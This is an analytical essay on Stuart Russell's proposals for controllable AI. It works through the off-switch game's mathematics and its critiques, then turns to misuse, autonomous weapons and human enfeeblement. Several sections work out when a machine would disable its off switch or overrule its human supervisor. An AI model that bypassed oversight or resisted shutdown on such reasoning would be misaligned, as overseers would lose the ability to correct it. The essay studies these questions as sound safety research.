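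The second code matters because Harriet and Robbie must use the same one. If she uses the natural code and he reads it backwards, he makes 90 of the wrong thing whenever she has a clear preference, and the average payoff falls to $24.80. She would do much better if Robbie ignored her. In this game the natural code is the obvious choice, but a shared payoff doesn't guarantee that two players will understand each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future research.

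### Testing demonstrations meant to teach

They did test whether teaching helps in a larger problem. A simulated robot moved around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. For the first half, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and chose its own path using the rewards it had inferred.

The simulated human steered in one of two ways. The "expert" collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The "teacher" gave up some reward to show the robot a path whose features better reflected the whole map. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The teacher visits both good areas.

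The experiment tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of rewards, in versions with three and with ten reward features. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on the rewards it inferred instead of the true ones. The other two measures were how far the inferred rewards were from the true rewards, and how far the paths they implied were from the true paths. The teacher did better on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). Those statistics make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how much better the robot performed.

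The experiment had no human participants. The program that played the teacher used the robot's learning method in its calculations, an advantage few human teachers would have. The experiment shows that a good teacher can beat an expert, but it did not test whether ordinary users would teach well.

Designers who assume that users will behave like experts face a problem, because a user who understands the robot has a reason to break that assumption. In the office-supplies game this is harmless. If Robbie takes Harriet for an expert and sees her make one of each, he will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, but he will still make 50 of each. In other settings, the same mistake could lead a robot to do the wrong thing.

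### What the plain-language version leaves out

The second principle requires only that the machine be uncertain, whereas the game requires a particular prior that both players know. A Robbie who starts out sure that θ is between 0.6 and 1 is still uncertain, but he will make 90 paperclips whatever Harriet does, because that is the best choice for every value he considers possible. If a paperclip is really worth 20¢ to her, she gets $18 when she could have had $72. Russell's rule against giving any possible preference a starting probability of zero would prevent this, but the word "uncertain" doesn't imply that rule.

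The third principle leaves out how the machine infers preferences from behaviour. In the game, Robbie can work out exactly how Harriet's choice depends on θ, because she plays rationally and he knows it. In the book, Russell compares this assumption of rationality to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, but adds that it is probably much worse, since people are "not even close to being rational".

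In a follow-up to the grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfection, too many rewards could explain the same path, so the human couldn't show it which was right. It did best when it expected the human to choose well usually but not always. Someone has to choose that setting, and the principles don't specify how.

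The principles also leave out the amount of computation needed to find a solution, which stays large even after the reduction to one planner. The imaginary coordinator has to choose a rule that gives Harriet an action for every possible θ. With three actions and only a hundred possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could solve the office-supplies game exhaustively, but for the grid they had to use simple linear rewards and accept an approximate answer.

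## Why an uncertain machine would let itself be switched off

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an intelligent machine would let them do this. They modelled the question as an assistance game. Such games are usually hard to solve, but this one is small enough to work out by hand.

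Russell calls this the core of the control problem. People are in serious trouble if a machine won't let them switch it off, but if it lets them, they may be able to control it in other ways too. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors tried to redesign a machine's objective so that it would accept shutdown. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley group wanted to give the machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

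### Act, switch off or wait

Robbie has a plan worth some amount U to Harriet, which is positive if the plan is good for her and negative if it is bad. Harriet knows U but can't simply write her preferences down for Robbie, who knows only how probable the different values of U are. He moves first and has three choices. He can act without asking, which includes any way of getting around her oversight, such as disabling the off switch. He can switch himself off. Or he can tell her the plan and wait for her to permit it or switch him off.

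| Robbie's choice | Payoff if Harriet would permit the plan | Payoff if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch himself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | U | 0 |

As in any assistance game, the payoffs are Harriet's.

Suppose Harriet is rational, so she permits the plan when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then pays U for a good plan and 0 for a bad one, which is the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as Robbie would get by acting, and at least as much as he would get by switching himself off. The same must be true on average:

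E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks the plan could be either good or bad. It improves on acting because a bad plan gets stopped, and on switching himself off because a good plan still goes ahead. His incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains, and it is positive even if he is highly confident that Harriet will like the plan.

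The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Harriet knows what the plan is worth to her and always decides accordingly.
- Robbie cares only about Harriet's payoff and chooses whatever has the highest expected value.
- Waiting is free, and the plan is worth just as much afterwards.
- Robbie has no other way to learn U, since otherwise he might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.
- They play only once.

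Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a version in 1967, showing that someone who maximises expected utility should never expect to do worse by getting free information before a decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's theorem also requires the decision-maker to be certain of updating their beliefs correctly. A machine might reasonably doubt that it will, because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation and hardware can fail. Designers might also prefer a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such a machine will sometimes turn down free information that might mislead it.

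### Booking a hotel

In the book's example, Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and is considering booking an expensive hotel for her. He isn't sure how she will feel about the hotel and its price, so he treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely for what the booking is worth to her.

If he books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of that range, 10. If he drops the booking, it is 0. If he waits, there is a 60% chance that Harriet will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40% chance that she will refuse, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Russell gets the same three figures. Waiting is worth 8 more than booking without asking because it avoids the bookings Harriet would have refused, which have a 40% chance of occurring and are worth −20 to her on average.

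If the range were −60 to +40 instead, the average would be −10, and Robbie would drop the plan if he couldn't ask. Waiting for an answer would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so he has no reason to switch himself off either. This matters because a machine that switched itself off whenever it was in doubt would be safe but useless.

Robbie's willingness to wait depends on what controls the switch. Suppose the range is the original one, but Harriet is replaced by a faulty fuse that cuts his power 40% of the time, regardless of the hotel. The fuse stops him as often as Harriet would, but waiting to see whether it blows is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 he expects from bypassing it and booking. Harriet's refusals help him because she stops the bookings that would be bad for her.

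Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Harriet. He then has nothing to learn from her. If she never makes mistakes, waiting is also worth 10, so he is indifferent. If there is a 1% chance that she will wrongly refuse, waiting is worth 9.9, and he books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of an action's value to the human, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Machines built on the standard model have the same certainty about their objective.

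### How many mistakes Harriet can make

Real people do make mistakes. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. She now approves a good hotel with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 30 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 18 − 26*e*

If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 15.4, which is much better than booking at once. Waiting and booking at once are worth the same when 18 − 26*e* = 10, which makes *e* 4/13, or about 31%. If Robbie thinks she is wrong more often than that, he will book the hotel without asking her.

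That margin shrinks quickly as Robbie becomes more confident that the plan is good. In the table below, the range of possible values is always 100 wide, and only its position changes.

| Range of values Robbie considers possible | Value of acting | Value of waiting if Harriet is never wrong | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which Robbie won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
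| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 80 | 30 | 32 | 2 | 5.9% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Robbie will wait only if the gain from waiting is greater than the loss it causes. In the last row, he will wait only if the loss to Harriet from being interrupted is less than 0.005 and she is wrong less than about once in ten thousand decisions. The theorem still holds there, and Robbie still has an incentive to wait if Harriet is perfect, but the incentive is so small that almost any imperfection outweighs it.

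The range from −10 to 90 is Neth's example. The errors could arise because Robbie mishears Harriet, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Neth uses the example to show that a machine can have reason to learn from people without having reason to defer to them, though the original paper treats the two as nearly the same. If Harriet's answer is wrong 2% of the time, waiting and then doing as she decides is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If Robbie could hear her answer and then do as he liked, he would lose nothing by listening, but he would book the hotel even if she said no.

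Sometimes people would not want a machine to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is meeting it well. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the child's limited reasoning.

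The same calculation can go wrong without the machine noticing. Neth accepts that overruling Harriet is reasonable if Robbie's starting beliefs are reasonable, but those beliefs come from his designers. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If Harriet can make mistakes, the designers instead have to get Robbie's prior beliefs about her preferences roughly right, which may be just as hard. They also need a good estimate of how often she errs. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a machine can't work out both a person's rewards and how rational they are from their behaviour without some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

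Neth's objection seems right to me only as an objection to a guarantee.

It does not refute the weaker claim that a machine has some reason to wait when it doubts a plan, and more reason the more harm the plan might do.

### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate makes Harriet as likely to approve a disastrous hotel as a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Harriet permits a plan with probability

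1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is perfect, and as β grows her decisions approach coin flips. If β is 10, she approves a hotel worth −5 to her 38% of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2% of the time.

In the hotel example, this Harriet gets about 14% of her decisions wrong, and waiting is worth 16.5. If that error rate were the same whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth only 14.4. Robbie also stops waiting only when her error rate reaches about 36%, instead of 31%. People who are careful about big decisions therefore give a machine more reason to defer than their overall error rate suggests.

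For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives a formula for the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

π(U) is the probability that Harriet permits a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules Robbie's best guess. The first term is what Robbie gains because her decisions depend on U, and it grows with his uncertainty. The second is what he would expect to lose if she overruled him at random, like the faulty fuse. Robbie waits when the first term is larger.

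Suppose Harriet is perfectly rational and Robbie's uncertainty follows a bell curve with the same mean and variance as in the hotel example. The first term is then about 10.8 and the second 3.6, so the incentive to wait is the difference, 7.2, which is close to the 8 found earlier. Robbie has an incentive to wait only if better plans make Harriet more likely, on average, to say yes, because otherwise the first term could not be positive.

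### The 2017 reanalysis

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that bell curves and this particular model of error are often unnatural assumptions. They also thought the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and Harriet was not one. They therefore treated Harriet's mistakes as the choices of a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Chance first picks U, then picks whether Harriet wants the best outcome or the worst, and Robbie sees neither.

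In their main theorem, Robbie's choice depends on just five numbers. For the hotel, these are the probability that it is good for Harriet (0.6), its average value if it is good (30) and if it is bad (−20), and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. The value of waiting is

(chance the plan is good) × (chance she permits it) × (average gain) + (chance the plan is bad) × (chance she permits it) × (average loss)

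where the average loss is a negative number. With the same error rate in both cases, this gives 18 − 26*e* again. The printed theorem has a slip in its last term, using the chance that Harriet is right about a bad plan instead of the chance that she is wrong, but the proof has the correct version.

The two kinds of mistake affect Robbie very differently. If Harriet never approves a bad hotel, she can wrongly refuse up to 44% of good ones before he stops asking. If she never refuses a good hotel, he gains by asking unless she also approves every bad one, and even then he loses nothing. A machine has a reason to get around its supervisor when she might block good plans. A supervisor who approves too much gives it no such reason, although she also provides less protection.

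Wängberg and colleagues' theorem that the five numbers settle the matter holds when Harriet's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the plan is. Their claim that it holds for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality is too strong. Their calculation uses the average value of all good hotels, when it needs the average value of the good hotels that Harriet approves. These averages differ if she is more careful when more is at stake. For the Harriet with β = 10, the five numbers give 14.6 for waiting, but the correct value is 16.5.

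Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make two different criticisms in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The first is that it is unrealistic to model an irrational person as someone trying to minimise their own utility. With only two options, this modelling choice doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the wrong option is always the worse one. The more serious criticism is that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anything about Harriet's preferences, although learning them is the point of an assistance game.

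In their own version, the person first reveals preferences in some ordinary decision, such as whether a shop should refund a customer. The robot learns from these preferences and then chooses whether to act, defer or do nothing. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational person. If the person is only boundedly rational, meaning rational within the limits of their abilities, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A system that produces a single best guess doesn't do this.

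Benavoli and colleagues also point out that some apparent mistakes aren't the person's fault. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the robot, so forcing people to choose can weaken its incentive to defer.

### Why designers can't just add more doubt

Designers could make Robbie more willing to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for customers with varying tastes, and each customer gives the robot a rough indication of what they want. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to customers. The loss was steeper when the robot had more possible actions to choose from, because a robot that discounts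 what its customer has told it is less likely to propose the right one.

An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct, and an underconfident one isn't much use. The researchers expect this trade-off to get worse as machines make more complex decisions. It also gives companies a reason to build overconfident robots, if customers notice unhelpfulness before risk.

### What the book tells lay readers

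Russell first makes the argument without numbers, then adds a diagram and a few lines of arithmetic in the hotel example. An endnote gives the general proof, which uses integrals. The proof compares waiting only with acting and leaves out the easier comparison with switching off. The condition that the plan might be good comes from that second comparison.

Russell acknowledges some of his assumptions, including that Harriet knows her own preferences "in this simple case". He then discusses two complications. If asking takes up Harriet's time, Robbie will ask less often, and if she is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when he occasionally does something she dislikes. If she sometimes acts against her own interests, he will be less inclined to defer to her. Russell thinks this is right, and gives his own version of the toddler example, in which a naughty two-year-old tries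 to switch off a car in the middle of the freeway.

He gives no figures for either complication, so a reader can't tell how quickly the incentive shrinks. He says only that he is confident the connection between deference and uncertainty will hold despite them. It holds in the calculations above, but its strength depends on the numbers chosen.

In his New York Times essay, Russell (2019) gave a much simpler version of the argument, writing that uncertainty about objectives implies that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". His own hotel example contradicts "always", because Robbie would book the room without asking if it expected Harriet to be wrong a third of the time.

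## Misuse, autonomous weapons and human enfeeblement

A machine that defers to people will also defer to people with bad intentions. Suppose Harriet is a blackmailer and her robot, Robbie, drafts a letter threatening to expose her neighbour. The letter is worth 50 to Harriet and −500 to the neighbour, but the off-switch game counts only Harriet's payoff. Robbie's uncertainty about what she wants only makes him show her the letter first, and he sends it once she approves.

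The first principle refers to human preferences in general, so a Robbie who followed it fully might count the neighbour's 500 too. But Harriet can instead get a machine that serves only her, or one built on the standard model. Russell accepts this in the book's last chapter, where a "Dr. Evil" plotting world domination ignores any rules about how to design machines. Russell worries less that Dr. Evil will succeed than that Dr. Evil will lose control of a badly designed machine with evil objectives and access to weapons.

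Russell wants to address misuse through governance, but in 2019 he thought nobody could yet write useful rules about control. He thought a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no effect, because those terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method for making AI meet them. If his approach succeeded, regulators could publish design templates, each with a proof of safety. Companies would have to follow one before selling software or connecting it to the internet, much as app developers have to pass Apple's tests.

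Criminals would ignore the templates, so Russell also wants an international campaign against cybercrime, starting by expanding the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on the subject. He admits that the police are already losing to ordinary malware, and cites an estimate of two billion victims and $600 billion in annual costs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested using good superintelligent machines to destroy bad ones. Russell would use whatever tools are available, but the thought of people hiding in bunkers while the machines fight doesn't reassure him.

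### Surveillance, forgery and persuasion

Most of the misuse described in chapter 4 requires much less capable machines than Dr. Evil's. Russell starts with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which opened letters, monitored phone calls and kept files on most households. It eventually collected more information than any human organisation could process. Software that understands speech, text and video removes that limit. Russell writes that if a state used such software for control, every citizen would in effect have a personal Stasi officer on duty around the clock.

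The next step is to change what people do. Blackmail suits reinforcement learning because the money it brings in is a perfect reward signal. When Russell suggested to a security expert in early 2015 that automated blackmail might soon be feasible, the expert told him it was already happening. A system can improve propaganda in the same way, by tracking whether someone opens a message and how long they spend on it, then adjusting the next one.

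A government could also score its citizens' behaviour and reward or punish them accordingly. Russell thinks this repeats the mistake of the standard model, with people in place of machines. Citizens would maximise the official score, and visiting a sick friend would become a way to earn points.

Russell proposes a right to "mental security", the right to live in a largely true information environment. He knows this conflicts with free speech, and his practical suggestions are modest. Fact-checkers could have professional licences, as notaries do. Websites could make lying more expensive, as some hotel sites do by accepting reviews only from guests who have paid for a room. The law could punish people who fake recordings of others.

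Scott Alexander thought the chapter overstated several dangers, including deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). In his January 2020 Slate Star Codex review, he wrote that deepfakes had been available for a couple of years with no consequences worse than a few teenagers making pornography. He also doubted that fake video was much worse than older kinds of forgery, asking why a commander who would launch missiles because of a fake video of the president would not do the same because of a fake memo.

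A 2024 fraud in Hong Kong suggests one answer. An employee of the engineering firm Arup received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer and suspected a scam. He dropped his doubts after a video call with deepfakes of the officer and other colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. Fake pornography has also become a much bigger problem than Alexander's remark implied. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

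Alexander's view has held up better on politics. In October 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, by the news site The Record, described a Russian campaign that used the chatbot to fake leaked documents. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough that officials denied them, but forged documents are one of the older methods Alexander had in mind. The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. Deepfakes have seriously harmed particular people and companies, but they have done much less damage to people's general ability to tell what is true.

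### Jobs and decisions

Russell uses house painting to explain how better technology creates jobs at first and destroys them later. The width of the brush stands for the level of technology, and the number of painters depends on how much painting people buy and how much labour it takes. With a brush one hair wide, a house takes thousands of person-years and nobody pays for it. With a ten-centimetre brush, most homeowners can afford a painter, and thousands of people find work. When one person manages a hundred painting robots, a house takes an hour and very few painters are left.

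Russell expects most industries to end up in the later stage. Optimists often point out that the number of US bank tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, despite cash machines. He replies that the population grew by 50% and the financial sector by more than 400% over the same period, and that about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs between 2010 and 2016. He thinks most people will eventually earn their living from services that others prefer to get from a human being, such as coaching, companionship and care. These jobs will pay well only if people learn to do them much better, which he thinks will take decades of research into what makes lives go well.

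In 2020 Alexander wrote that automation did not seem to be destroying jobs and might not do so in the near future. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an article about Russell's Reith Lectures, dismisses predictions of both mass unemployment and total leisure as historically illiterate, arguing that the factory, the car and the computer changed what societies did as well as how they did it.

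The evidence since then is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers had held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in exposed occupations in Denmark.

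Russell also warned that automation increases the share of income going to the owners of machines. In December 2026, the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This decline is in the direction Russell predicted, although many things besides AI affect workers' share of income. Mass unemployment has not arrived, so Alexander was right about the years he discussed.

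Russell's other concern about work is machines with authority over people. He describes a scene from the film *Elysium* in which a robot parole officer extends a man's sentence and tells him off for his attitude. People subject to such machines lose their say in decisions about their own lives. Russell argues that even if the designers are really the ones deciding, their failure to consider each person's circumstances suggests that they place little value on other people's lives. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions, but he wasn't sure how much difference it would make, because leaving the decision to a machine is often cheaper.

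Such decisions can also be biased. Alexander objected that the most popular examples of bias show only that an algorithm can't satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once, which people can't do either. Russell mentions the same result. Suppose, for example, that Harriet runs a bank and Robbie labels loan applicants "safe" or "risky". The applicants belong to two groups, and in each group 90% of the people he labels safe would repay, as would 30% of those he labels risky.

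| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 80 | 40 |
| Labelled risky | 20 | 60 |
| Would repay, out of 100 | 78 | 54 |
| Would repay but labelled risky | 6 | 18 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 8% | 33% |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, which satisfies one definition of fairness. But if Harriet refuses everyone labelled risky, a good borrower in group B is about four times as likely to be turned away as one in the other group, which violates another definition. When the groups repay at different rates, Robbie can satisfy both definitions only if his predictions are perfect.

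Some bias comes simply from choosing the wrong objective, not from conflicting definitions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the bias came from the designers' choice of objective, this case illustrates Russell's argument better than most of the examples in his chapter.

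Alexander's complaint is fairer when applied to Russell's account of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms wiped out $1 trillion of share value in minutes. Russell writes that the only solution was to shut down the exchange. According to the US regulators' report, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading of one futures contract.

Alexander worried most about the effect on the field's reputation. He granted that a careful reader would find Russell's caveats, but thought a less careful one would come away frightened. If deepfakes turned out to be a minor problem, people might later ask why they should believe the same scientists about superintelligence. He partly dismissed this worry because he thought society rarely punishes anyone for being wrong. There is little sign so far that the worry has come true. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google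 DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In extracts from his *Nature* review collected by Book Marks, David Leslie praised the book's discussion of misuse but thought Russell had neglected the good AI was already doing, such as detecting disease and helping with disaster relief.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

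Alexander doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, the misuse Russell has campaigned against most, in his detailed objections. The United Nations defines them as weapons that locate, select and eliminate human targets without human intervention. Russell points out that they don't need to be conscious or especially clever, since a chess program already decides for itself which enemy pieces to take. The Harop, an Israeli weapon with a ten-foot wingspan, can spend six hours searching an area for a target that matches its instructions, such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank, and then destroy it.

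Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, so a small group could launch a million of them if it could afford the hardware. Google similarly handles billions of searches a day by adding computers instead of employees. If each remotely piloted drone needs its own operator, however, an army needs a million operators to attack with a million drones. This need for large numbers of willing people has always limited mass killing, and autonomous weapons would remove that limit.

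Russell classes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction and thinks they would suit an attacker better than nuclear weapons in some ways. They leave property intact and can select people by age, uniform or ethnic group. They also have no obvious threshold. Countries have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but an attack with small drones could grow gradually from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then ten thousand.

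Russell put this argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. It opens with a company's chief executive presenting the product on stage and ends with Russell himself warning that "the window to act is closing fast" (Common Dreams, 2017). Russell said in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the production company had come up with the stage presentation and the Future of Life Institute had paid for the film (Crowder, 2017). *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reported that he presented the film in Geneva in November 2017, at an event alongside UN talks on conventional weapons.

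The film *Slaughterbots* had over 70 million views by the time its makers released a sequel, according to Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, disputed its plot in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that nobody would develop defences, or that terrorists could get enough drones for a massive attack. These are good objections to the film as a forecast, but they weaken the argument about scale less, because that argument depends on what a government could do if it chose to.

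Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they are more accurate than soldiers and would kill fewer civilians. Prospect contrasts this with the view of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that such machines are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should prohibit them. Greater accuracy might well save civilians when armies are trying to spare them, but it also makes the weapons more useful to an attacker who wants to kill one ethnic group.

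Diplomats have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that requires consensus. Support for a treaty is broad. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for a resolution on AI weapons. A week earlier, a Peruvian ambassador had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years to draft the treaty.

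The UN conference that had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately held it up with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It ended on 21 November without a mandate for negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted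 the outcome.

Russell's plan for governance relies on governments to restrain whoever builds the machines, but in the United States the developer Anthropic has tried to restrict how the government uses its models. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

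*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explained that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. A developer that can influence its models after delivery has some power to prevent their misuse, and the ruling lets the government treat that power as a reason not to buy from the developer.

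### Why good machines might still weaken people

Russell thinks people could lose the ability to run their own civilisation even if nobody misused the machines. He estimates that more than 100 billion people have ever lived, and that they have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching. This was necessary because written knowledge is useless until someone learns it. Machines, however, can use knowledge as well as store it. Russell argues that once they can run civilisation by themselves, each generation will no longer have a practical reason to learn how, and the lost ability would be very hard to recover.

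Suppose learning medicine takes Harriet effort equivalent to a loss of 10, and the skill used to be worth 30 to her. Robbie now diagnoses illnesses better than she ever could, so the skill is worth only 4 to her, for the satisfaction of having it. Her knowledge would also help society check its machines and manage without them if they failed. Say this is worth 0.01 to each of a thousand other people, or 10 in total. The combined benefit of 14 exceeds the effort, but Harriet would get only 4 of that benefit, so she doesn't learn medicine. If everyone reasons as she does, nobody will be left who can check Robbie's work. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons.

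In this example, the value of the skill fell from 30 to 4 because Robbie does the job well, not because of a design flaw. Russell expects well-designed machines to refuse some requests for help, as in his shoelaces example. But he also expects "myopic, lazy humans" to disagree, and a machine that defers to people will let them overrule it, even if they then lose the skills they need to stay in charge.

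Russell illustrates human enfeeblement with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. A vast Machine meets everyone's needs, and people communicate through screens, listen to lectures and avoid meeting face to face. They understand less and less about how the Machine works, until engineering turns into ritual and nobody can stop it from breaking down. Kuno, the main character, sees this happening and complains that "we cannot make it do our will now". People lose control because they have forgotten how to repair the Machine, not because it rebels.

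Russell considers the solution to enfeeblement cultural rather than technical. People would have to value ability and independence for their own sake, much like a modern version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. He acknowledges that this would mean engineering people's preferences on a global scale, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. This remedy is uncomfortable because Russell objects to social-media algorithms for changing what people want, and a few pages earlier he urges "extreme caution" about any such project.

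Several studies have since measured how people's skills change when AI does part of the work. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

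Trained professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes over the same months may explain the drop.

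Trials of AI tutors in 2026 had conflicting results. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, found that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. Teachers led those sessions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. In Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that adding an AI tutor to Khan Academy's lessons made little difference because students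 seldom used it.

AI can therefore weaken skills or build them, and how people use it seems to matter a great deal. The studies don't settle Russell's argument, because the students still had exams to pass and the doctors still had patients to examine, so everyone had a reason to be competent. Russell worries about what happens when those reasons are gone, perhaps over several generations.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond skills. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Each also comes under competitive pressure to rely on people less, because a company that kept its human staff on principle would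 lose business to one that replaced theirs with AI.

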